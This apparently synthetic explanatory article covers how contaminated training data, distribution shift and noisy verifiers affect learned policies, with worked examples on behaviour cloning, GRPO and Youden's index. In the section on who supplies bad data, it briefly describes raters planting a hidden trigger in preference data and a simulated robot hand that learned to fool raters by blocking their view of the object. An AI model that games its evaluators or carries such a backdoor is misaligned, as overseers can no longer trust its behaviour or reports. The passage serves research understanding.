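# How contaminated training data and distribution shift affect learned policies

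## What is contaminated training data, and how does it differ from distribution shift?

Training data are contaminated when some of them come from a source other than the one the system's builders meant it to learn from. For example, a company may want a model to learn from expert programmers, but some of the examples come from beginners. Or it may pay people to compare answers carefully, but some of them click at random. Distribution shift occurs when a system encounters situations unlike the ones it trained on, even if the training data were exactly what the builders wanted. Either problem can make a trained system act badly, and the two failures often look alike from the outside. Statisticians have worked on contamination since the 1960s, mostly for simple quantities such as an average. Contamination is harder to handle when the system is learning a rule for acting, because a bad action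 also changes the situations the system faces next.

### Policies, reward and regret

A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to an action or, more often, to a probability for each possible action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer. A *training signal* is anything a policy learns from, such as a demonstration, a page of text, a rating, a reward or the choice of situations it practises on.

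Training assigns each action a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the policy to increase it. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. The *regret* of a policy π is J* − J(π), where J(π) is the average return of π and J* is the average return of the best available policy. Both J* and J(π) are defined by the true reward, so a policy trained with a faulty scorer can collect a lot of recorded reward and still have large regret.

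### Three ways to train a policy

The simplest way to learn a policy from fixed data is to copy the recorded behaviour. *Behaviour cloning* trains the policy to give high probability to the actions demonstrators took, without using a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it as the first baseline for any work with fixed data, but notes that it cannot easily do better than the recorded behaviour. Its errors also compound, because one wrong action leads to a situation that no demonstrator recorded, where another error is more likely. In the classical analysis that Lambert retells, a policy that disagrees with its demonstrator on a fraction δ of steps can build up a loss proportional to δL² over a run of L steps.

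*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy with a score instead of demonstrations. The policy acts and receives rewards, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high return. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, produced by an unknown policy or a mixture of several, and cannot try anything new. How well the policy learns then depends heavily on *coverage*, which is how fully the log includes the situations and actions that a good policy would visit.

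*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is used for the many tasks where nobody can write down a score. The builders start from a language model that can follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared used about 10,000 examples to train the model to follow instructions and about 100,000 prompts to train the reward model. As of 2026, most RLHF systems also subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting version, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved.

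### The mixture formula

The standard description of contaminated data is a mixture:

P = (1 − ε)·P_clean + ε·P_other

Here P is the distribution of the training data, P_clean is the source the builders intended, P_other is the source of any other data that got in, and ε is the *contamination rate*, between 0 and 1. Under this formula, each record comes from P_other with probability ε and from P_clean otherwise. Peter Huber introduced this model in 1964. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in his version, P_clean was a normal distribution, ε was a known constant and P_other could be any distribution.

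"Clean" means intended, which is not quite the same as correct. Experts make mistakes too, and those belong to P_clean.

The contamination rate ε is an average over the whole dataset. In a particular situation s, the rate is ε·P_other(s)/P(s), which can be far higher than ε if the bad records cluster there. A dataset that is 4% contaminated overall can therefore consist mostly of bad records in the few situations that matter.

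*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models each demonstrator as a mixture of good and suboptimal behaviour. Demonstrator i produces good behaviour with probability α_i, so that person's contamination rate is 1 − α_i. In one experiment, α_i lies between 0.05 and 0.15 for everyone, so nearly all the data are bad. Learning is still possible under the assumption that all demonstrators mix the same two behaviours in different proportions, because the differences between demonstrators help identify which actions belong to the same behaviour. The mixture does not reveal which behaviour is the good one, so the method uses a few expert queries to find out.

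Under *Huber contamination*, an opponent chooses P_other without seeing the clean records, and can add bad records but not remove good ones. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, contrasts this with the stronger model of *adversarial corruption*, in which an opponent reads the whole clean sample of n records and replaces any εn of them with anything. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes the minor difference that Huber's model fixes the number of bad records only on average, while adversarial corruption caps it. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an *oblivious* opponent of intermediate strength, who can coordinate the bad records with each other but not with the clean ones.

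A small fraction ε of corrupted data does not by itself limit the damage. In Kamath's example, an opponent can shift the mean as far as they like by moving a single data point. The median of the same normally distributed data has an error of only order 1/√n + ε, even against the stronger opponent. So the damage depends at least as much on the learning method as on the amount of bad data, and ordinary training is more like the mean because it averages over examples.

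Hiding the data from an opponent helps less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that for any given type of corruption, an opponent who sees the sample is no more dangerous than one who doesn't, provided the learner can collect polynomially more data and then train on a random subset of it. The learner may need much more data, since their bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, and some increase is unavoidable. The theorem also does not show that an opponent who can only add records is equivalent to one who can also delete them. For policies learned from fixed logs, there are further lower bounds on the damage, which depend on coverage.

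Most real contamination is probably milder than adversarial corruption, because tired raters don't tailor their errors to the rest of the dataset. The worst-case model is still useful because a guarantee against it also covers the milder cases.

### Who supplies the bad part

An *actor type* is a class of people or programs that produce training signals in the same way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys problems with human raters, most of which also apply to other suppliers of data.

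*Unskilled* actors try to do the job and can't. In one experiment the survey cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. *Careless* actors could do the job but lack the time or attention. *Self-interested* actors respond to what they are paid for, and pay per item favours cutting corners. Firms can be self-interested too. Lambert describes data vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

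*Exploitable* actors are honest, but a policy can learn to fool them. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand whose raters saw only a flat image. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping, and the raters approved. *Malicious* actors want the policy to fail. A rater might plant a hidden trigger by preferring the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether this was feasible for RLHF, although a similar attack on instruction data had already worked with very few examples.

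The same person can be several of these parties, and a program can be one too. Lambert reports that language models now write most instruction data, generate prompts, filter examples and judge answers, so the exploitable party may well be another model.

| Entry point | What the policy gets from it | Example of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Actions to copy | Unskilled drivers brake late in a fleet's driving logs |
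| Text | Words to predict | A malicious author plants pages for web crawlers to collect |
| Ratings | Preferences, by way of a reward model | A self-interested rater picks the longer answer without reading either |
| Graders | The reward itself | An exploitable judge model accepts confident wrong answers |
| Practice situations | The range of things it practises | A careless contractor fills a prompt set with near-duplicates |

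These pairings are only examples, and most types can enter at most points.

### Contamination comes before training, shift comes after

Blanchet and colleagues separate the two problems by when they happen. With contamination, the deployment distribution matches the intended distribution but the training distribution does not. Distribution shift is the reverse, so the training distribution matches the intended one and the deployment distribution does not. A policy can also fail when all three distributions agree, because the sample was too small. A statistician tries to undo contamination because it has already happened, but prepares for a bad case of distribution shift because it is still to come. These two approaches can conflict.

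*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) says that a shift requires a change in at least one of five parts of the interaction between a policy and its environment: the starting situations, how the policy observes situations, how hardware and software carry out the policy, how the environment responds to actions, and how rewards arise. Under this definition, a policy that reaches situations missing from its training data has a coverage problem, not a distribution shift. Many researchers use the term more loosely. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), for example, lists distribution shift among the known weaknesses of behaviour cloning with limited or imperfect demonstrations. The stricter usage seems worth keeping because more data from the same environment can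 fix poor coverage but not a change in the environment.

In this invented example, contamination and shift occur together. A hospital trains a triage policy by behaviour cloning on its own records, which include 10,000 patients who needed urgent care. Most clinicians marked all such patients as urgent, but a small group, who wrote 400 of these 10,000 records, marked half of their patients in each age group as able to wait. Of the 400 records, 300 were for patients over 75, and the 10,000 include only 500 patients of that age. The contamination rate is therefore 4% overall but 60% among the over-75s. A policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies in each age group will make 30% of urgent patients over 75 wait and about 0.5% of younger ones, or 2% of all urgent patients.

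Now the policy moves to a second hospital, where 40% of urgent patients are over 75. Its error rate rises from 2% to about 12%, although the policy itself has not changed. A policy trained on clean records would have made no errors at either hospital. The shift increased errors only because it brought more of the kind of patients whose training records were contaminated.

The second hospital could also differ in ways unrelated to the bad clinicians. Its blood-oxygen sensors may read high, it may run a compressed version of the policy on cheaper hardware, its operating theatre may be an ambulance ride away, or it may put more weight on waiting times. Perfect records from the first hospital would not protect against any of these differences.

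Ordinary testing can miss both contamination and distribution shift. If the first hospital checks the policy against held-out records from the same file, about 2% of those records contain the small group's wrong decisions, and the test counts matching them as correct. If trusted clinicians re-judged a few hundred of the over-75 cases, they would find the contamination before the move, but they would learn nothing about the other hospital's sensors.

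### Three uses of "regret"

Researchers use regret for three purposes, and a good result for one does not automatically carry over to another.

When used to evaluate a finished policy π, regret is the shortfall J* − J(π). *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) uses regret this way. Its learner deploys a policy after a trial phase, and mistakes during the trial don't count. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also evaluates RLHF on fixed data by the regret of the resulting policy.

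When mistakes during learning matter, because the trial patients are real, the relevant measure is *cumulative regret*, the running total of every shortfall during learning. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) studies repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs and proves that the smaller the cumulative regret, the larger the regret of the final recommendation must be. Finding the best option as fast as possible requires trying every option for a fixed share of the rounds, whereas keeping cumulative regret low requires trying the inferior ones only a logarithmic number of times.

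Regret can also guide training. In *unsupervised environment design*, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it, a teacher program generates practice levels for a student policy, often those where the student's regret is highest. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) explains that regret is low both on easy levels, where the student already does well, and on impossible ones, where even the best policy would fail. A teacher that only minimized the student's score would pick the impossible levels. If the teacher and student reach equilibrium, the student satisfies *minimax regret*, meaning its largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

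*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested regret-based training methods in an environment called *Cheese in the Corner*. Every regret-based method learned the intended goal, even when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished it from a lookalike goal. But computing true regret requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has, so practical systems estimate it. The estimates come from the same rewards that train the policy, so contaminated rewards can also distort the choice of training levels.

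## What does a policy learn when it copies a mixture of good and bad actors?

Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so it cannot learn from a faulty one. What the policy learns depends on who produced the demonstrations and in which situations. When several types of actor produced them, the ideal clone is a weighted average of the actors' policies, with weights that change during a run. A clone that samples its actions from this average often performs between the best and worst actors. A clone that always takes the most likely action can do better than all of the actors or worse than any of them.

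### The clone as a weighted average

Suppose that a single actor produced each run in the training data, and that nobody recorded the actor's type, k. Actors of type k follow the policy π_k. The *history* h is everything that has happened in the run so far, including earlier actions. Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy π to minimize the average of −log π(a|h) over the recorded actions a. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best solution gives each action the same probability as its frequency in the data after that history:

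π(a|h) = Σ_k P(k|h)·π_k(a|h)

The weight P(k|h) is the probability that the actor is of type k, given the history. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to

P(k)·P(s₁|k)·π_k(a₁|h₁)·π_k(a₂|h₂)·…

Here P(k) is the type's share of the runs, and P(s₁|k) is how often that type starts in situation s₁. The other factors are the probabilities that an actor of this type would take each earlier action. The environment's responses cancel out if they do not depend on who acted.

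Training pushes a network towards this calculation, without anyone programming it in, because information about who is acting helps predict the next action.

### An example with two actions

Suppose each step offers one right and one wrong action. Type A actors supply 70% of the runs and are right 90% of the time. Type B actors supply the other 30% and are right 20% of the time. At the first step, the clone gives the right action a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If it samples its action, it is right 69% of the time at that step, compared with 90% for type A, but if it takes the more likely action, it is always right.

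Now suppose the first action in the history is wrong. Type B makes that error 80% of the time and type A only 10%, so the probability of type B rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The chance that the next action is right falls to 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The wrong action is now more likely than the right one, and each further error raises the probability of type B.

| Actions so far | Probability of type B | Chance that a sampled next action is right | Likelier next action |
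|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 69% | Right |
| One right | 9% | 84% | Right |
| One right, then one wrong | 43% | 60% | Right |
| One wrong | 77% | 36% | Wrong |
| Two wrong | 96% | 22% | Wrong |

A clone that takes the likelier action never makes the first error on its own. But a motor can slip, or a person can hand over control after a bad move, and the clone would then be wrong at every later step. An error does the most harm at the start of a run, before any right actions have provided evidence for type A.

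A clone that instead samples from the formula reproduces whole runs with the same frequencies as the data, so 70% of its runs look like type A's and 30% look like type B's. Its average accuracy stays at 69% at every step, but its errors are concentrated in some runs. This can help when every step of a task must be right. On a ten-step task of this kind, the clone succeeds in 24% of runs, while a clone without memory, which is right 69% of the time at each step independently, succeeds in 2%.

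The weights also depend on the situation, which is one way a language model can come to misbehave only in some contexts.

### Mistaking a slip for evidence

The shift towards type B is correct if somebody else is acting, because a wrong first move by an unknown operator is a good reason to suspect a bad operator. But if the clone itself picked the action at random, the mistake isn't evidence of a bad operator, yet the formula still produces the same shift.

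*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this error, which it calls self-delusion, in cases where the hidden information is a fact about the world. In its smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from the expert's choices but cannot see where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. Because every box opened in the training data contained the prize, the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is one half.

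In a longer example with five slot machines, the expert knows the best machine and picks it 60% of the time. The model imitated this expert for twenty rounds without being told which machine was best. In two of the three printed runs, it kept repeating its early choices and settled on an inferior machine.

The remedy is to treat the policy's own actions as interventions. The formula for the weights then leaves out the factors for actions the policy chose itself, so the policy learns only from what those actions cause. With this change, all three slot-machine runs settled on the best machine. In the two-action example, the weights would stay at 70% and 30% throughout the run, because only the actions distinguish the two types. A clone that takes the more likely action would then recover from any slip at the next step. A clone that samples its actions would no longer have long stretches of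 either bad or good actions.

This remedy is hard to train into a policy from a fixed log. The policy has to learn what the expert would do after the policy's own slip, but the log only shows what followed the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the log contains every possible sequence, because the log still doesn't show the hidden fact behind each one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a more optimistic account of training in two stages. The model first learns the structure of the task from recorded data, which takes most of the data, and a smaller amount of online practice then removes the delusion.

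According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the delusion is large when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's actions, for instance when the expert is perfectly consistent and the environment is noisy. It is small when the environment's responses reveal the fact anyway.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as a new word arrived at each turn. The researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers scored only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the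 planted errors could not lower the score just by carrying forward into later totals. Larger models had the problem too, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

Task difficulty also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of models and found that they could still keep a counter that only adds one under conditions where they failed to keep the running total.

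The mixture formula would predict these results for a model trained on both careful and careless text. But they don't show that the model is estimating who is writing, since a general tendency to continue patterns would produce the same results.

### When averaging removes errors

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a clone can outperform every expert it learned from. In the paper's basic model, each expert is equally likely to have labelled any given input. A clone that samples from the learned distribution then earns, in expectation, the average of the experts' rewards, so it cannot beat the best expert. Lowering the sampling *temperature* shifts probability towards the most likely actions. Near zero temperature, the clone in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, which can outperform all of them.

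One of their propositions covers a single noisy expert, who picks an action at random with probability ρ and otherwise picks a best one. The random errors are spread evenly over all the actions, so the best action remains the most likely for any ρ below 1. A clone with enough data and a low enough temperature therefore outperforms this expert. Another proposition covers experts who are each perfect in their own area and random elsewhere, and a low temperature lets the clone outperform them too.

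They tested the idea on chess by training small language models on the written moves of human games from Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. Each model's training data included only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that averaging mainly removes occasional blunders.

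The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy 1500 player, while players near 1500 share weaknesses that a vote cannot remove. They did find less variety in the moves of the higher-rated datasets. But they could measure variety only in common positions, mostly openings, and compared only three datasets, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

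When actors make the same errors, a majority vote can make a clone less accurate. In the two-action example, if b is the probability of type B, the next action is right with probability 0.9 − 0.7b. The more likely action is the right one when b is below 4/7, or about 57%. Just above that point, a clone that samples is right almost half the time, while a clone that takes the more likely action is always wrong.

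The hospital example in the previous section works the same way. Only 30% of the records for urgent patients over 75 were wrong, so a triage policy that always took the more likely action would have made no errors. But if the careless clinicians had marked all of their older patients as able to wait, instead of half, 60% of these records would have been wrong, and the same rule would have made every urgent patient over 75 wait.

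Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a clone can outperform its sources. One of these, *skill denoising*, is the majority vote, which requires the sources to make uncorrelated errors. They tested it by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on invented facts from simulated experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. The vote worked with such poor experts because each wrong belief was chosen at random, so the wrong answers rarely matched. With only two possible answers, all the wrong answers to a question would have been the same.

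*Skill selection* does not need uncorrelated errors. It needs people to contribute mostly on subjects they know about, as when lawyers write most of the text about law. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that outperforming both requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x))·(g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is expert a's expected reward on input x and g_a(x) is the probability that an example with input x came from expert a. Half of this quantity is the amount by which a clone that samples beats the average of its two teachers. Contamination can make it negative. If careless staff handle most of the difficult cases, for example, the clone does worse than that average. *Skill generalization* means combining facts from different sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

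### What mixing robot operators costs

These theorems assume unlimited data and ideal learning. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens with a small dataset from real people. The study used robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations in which people steer a simulated robot arm by remote control. Robomimic labels its six operators by experience, two as Better, two as Okay and two as Worse. The study used the Better and Worse pairs, with 50 demonstrations from each person on each task. In the Square task the robot places a square nut on a rod, and in the Can task it moves a can from one bin to another.

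On Square, they trained 768 behaviour-cloning policies on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each set supplied by the Worse operators. They trained another 216 policies on Can. They ran each policy for up to 200 seconds from each of the same 100 starting positions and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could score the same runs under any shorter time limit.

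Their main measure is the *data multiple*, the number of demonstrations one set needs to match the success rate of an all-Better set, divided by the number in the all-Better set. On Square, with robomimic's standard limit of 25 seconds, the multiple for an all-Worse set was 1.55, so it took about 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones. With a limit of 100 seconds, the multiple fell to 1.11. Most of the apparent difference in quality on this task was therefore a difference in speed. The Worse operators' demonstrations lasted almost twice as long on average, and policies trained on them were slow too. On Can, a longer limit helped much less, reducing the multiple only from 1.88 to 1.61.

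Guo and colleagues then asked whether a mixed set is as useful as the sum of its parts. If a Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a Better one, a half-and-half set should need 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. It needed 13% more than that (95% interval 6% to 21%). The excess was 13% to 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. On Can, it was 9%.

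| Square task | 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data multiple, all-Worse set | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Data multiple predicted for a half-and-half set | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| Data multiple measured for a half-and-half set | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Success with 100 demonstrations, all-Better | 55% | 57% |
| Success with 100 demonstrations, half-and-half | 38% | 47% |
| Success with 100 demonstrations, all-Worse | 35% | 52% |

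Replacing half of the Worse operators' demonstrations with good ones lowered the policies' success rate at 100 seconds from 52% to 47%. This is the study's most surprising result, but also one of its less certain ones. The interval for the difference runs from 1 to 9 percentage points, and with 24 demonstrations instead of 100, policies trained on the two kinds of set did about equally well.

Part of the excess could have come from the training procedure, which draws longer demonstrations more often. The Worse operators therefore provided 66% of the training samples when they supplied half the demonstrations. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained another 576 policies, half of them with a procedure that draws every demonstration equally often. The excess was 14% with that procedure and 15% with the original one.

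A more likely cause is the mixing of styles. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on a single Better operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on both Better operators together. Earlier work proposed that operators who work at different speeds pair the same situation with different movements, which Guo and colleagues consider consistent with their results. Memory may also matter, though the study did not test this. The policies reset their memory every ten steps, or half a second, so they had little history for identifying which operator's style they were following. A policy with so little history could switch between styles in the middle of a movement.

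Worse demonstrations that a team already has can still be worth keeping, since adding them to an existing Better set raised the success rate in all four comparisons. New Worse demonstrations take longer to record than Better ones. At the 25-second limit, building a Square dataset from the Worse operators instead of the Better ones saves money only if the Worse operators earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay.

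The study covers four operators and two simulated tasks. Its intervals measure variation between training runs, so they don't show how much the results would change with different operators.

### When the majority strategy stops working

A mixture can also cause failure even when every demonstration in it is good. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) designed a test called TuckBox, in which a real robot arm has to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slide the bin into place, and one third pick it up and move it first. Both strategies work in training. Before the test, the experimenters changed the weight distribution inside the bin. The robot could not see this change, which made sliding unreliable.

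The trained policy failed every time because it always slid the bin. A clone that sampled strategies in the proportions of the data would have picked the bin up in about a third of its runs. This policy sharpened a two-to-one majority for sliding into sliding every time, which eliminated the strategy that still worked. The same sharpening removes blunders in chess.

CUPID, a data curation method, estimates how the policy's success rate would change if each demonstration counted slightly more in training. It runs the trained policy, labels each run a success or a failure, and uses gradients to estimate which demonstrations made the actions in those runs more likely. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in failed runs get low scores. After retraining on the data CUPID chose, the policy picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs, about as well as when someone who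 knew which strategy was robust chose the data.

Methods that rank demonstrations by quality did not help. They rated the pick-up demonstrations as worse because these varied more than the sliding ones, so sliding remained dominant. CUPID succeeded because its test runs took place after the weight had changed and the failure had already appeared. It could not have predicted which strategy a future change would break.

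In another experiment by the same researchers, the policy relied on the wrong cue to choose between strategies. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both strategies were equally common in training, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. In front of a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations that created this association and raised the success rate to 84%.

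### Estimating who is skilled

The simplest way to limit the influence of bad actors is to score the demonstrations and drop the worst. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, score them by smoothness. They break the path of the robot's hand down into frequencies and add up the power, because they expect unskilled operators to make more jerky corrections. This needs no trained policy or test runs. On robomimic's Can task, where demonstrations by the best operators are labeled 3, dropping the worst-scoring half raised the average label of the rest from 1.99 to 2.53. CUPID reached 2.32, and a perfect ranking would have reached 2.67. Sojib and colleagues also collected 92 demonstrations from five older adults at a retirement facility, who taught a robot to open a microwave. Filtering these by smoothness gave a more successful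 policy than using all of them.

However, a better average label does not guarantee a better policy. In Agia and colleagues' robomimic tests, the method that kept the demonstrations with the best labels did not produce the most successful policies. On Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that adding Worse data helped. A smoothness score might also have chosen the wrong strategy in TuckBox, and it does not protect against saboteurs, who can move smoothly. Sojib and colleagues explicitly limit their method to honest mistakes.

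Other methods estimate each demonstrator's skill instead of the quality of each demonstration. ILEED (2022) learns the policy and each demonstrator's skill in each situation at the same time, so it can treat someone as an expert in one situation and a novice in another. Pan and colleagues point out that it assumes unskilled behaviour is random. Random errors are easy to average out, but the assumption fails when people share a bad habit.

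Pan and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, allows for consistent bad habits. It builds on their model from the previous section, in which all demonstrators mix one good and one bad behaviour. A classifier first learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If an action is typical of demonstrators with high estimated skill, it probably belongs to the good behaviour. The method uses these probabilities to update the skill estimates, retrains the classifier with the new estimates, and repeats. It restarts if all the skill estimates become nearly equal. In their tests, a single expert query worked about as well as five for identifying the good behaviour. Recorded rewards, which offline reinforcement learning uses, could supply the same information.

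The policy then practises in the environment and is rewarded for actions the classifier rates as good. Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and swimming robots with six demonstrators whose skill ranged from 10% to 90%. On a four-legged robot, the method scored about 6,100, against 1,300 for behaviour cloning and 1,400 for ILEED. A standard imitation method scored 5,700 when trained on only the good data. Part of the advantage over behaviour cloning and ILEED comes from practice, which neither of them includes. But three other methods that included practice scored no more than about 1,700.

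The two behaviours are harder to tell apart when demonstrators have similar skill. When every demonstrator's skill was between 5% and 15%, only 43% to 79% of the actions the classifier initially rated as good were actually good. Further training during practice raised this share to between 88% and almost 100%.

The main weakness of these tests is that the demonstrators were artificial. Pan and colleagues made each one by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an earlier version of it, so the data matched the method's central assumption exactly. Robomimic's operators fit that assumption less well. Even its two Better operators differed enough that pooling their demonstrations lowered the success rate, and a model with one good and one bad behaviour cannot represent two good ones that conflict.

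## When does a noisy reward slow learning, and when does it reverse it?

Training on rewards lets a policy go beyond its demonstrators, but makes it depend on whatever assigns the rewards. If a verifier makes random mistakes, training usually still improves the policy, but more slowly. Training makes the policy worse if wrong answers pass more often than right ones. This can happen even if the verifier is almost always correct at the start, because the policy may learn to produce the few kinds of wrong answer that pass.

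### How training uses right-or-wrong marks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard way to train language models on mathematics and code. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one.

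Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* (FP) is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the *false negative rate* (FN) is the share of right answers that fail. Statisticians combine the two in Youden's index:

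J = 1 − FP − FN

J is the verifier's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that passes right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. If wrong answers pass more often than right ones, J is negative.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from a survey of 58 studies. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50. Rule-based checkers often reject right answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2, while model judges tend to be too lenient. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, one learned grader accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

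### Why the sign of J sets the direction

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive an equation for how a policy changes under GRPO with an imperfect verifier. They reduce the policy's behaviour on a prompt to one number, p, the probability that its answer is bad. They write p as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training adjusts z.

1. A good answer passes with probability 1 − FN and a bad one with probability FP. The difference in average reward is J.
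2. The overall share of answers that pass is q = 1 − FN − J·p. The standard deviation of the rewards is therefore σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).
3. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J/σ(p).
4. Training multiplies each answer's advantage by the rate at which its log-probability changes with z. That rate is 1 − p for a bad answer and −p for a good one. Averaged over both kinds of answer, the push on z is −p(1 − p)·J/σ(p).
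5. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

With a learning rate of η, the result is

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ(p))·p²(1 − p)²

As long as p is between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, p does not change systematically. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and training removes whatever ability the policy had. A policy that starts at p = 1 stays there, because it never produces a good answer to reinforce.

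Here is the equation applied to three verifiers when half of the policy's answers are bad:

| | Perfect verifier | FP 0.2, FN 0.3 | FP 0.6, FN 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| J | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| dp/dt at p = 0.5 | −0.125η | −0.063η | +0.013η |

The verifier with J = 0.5 grades a quarter of these answers incorrectly, but the policy learns at half the normal speed. With J = −0.1, the policy slowly gets worse.

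Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5. This is accurate near p = 0.5, but the equation gives a longer delay later in training. With FP 0.2 and FN 0.3, reducing p from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 1% takes about five times as long. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation shrinks as nearly all answers become right, and dividing by it enlarges the remaining signal. False negatives keep the standard deviation large because some right answers still fail.

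The equation was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. The verifier's marks were changed at random, independently for each answer, and training ran for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. The model's accuracy on new problems started at about 12.8%. It rose to 20.8% with clean marks, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. With a false positive rate of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

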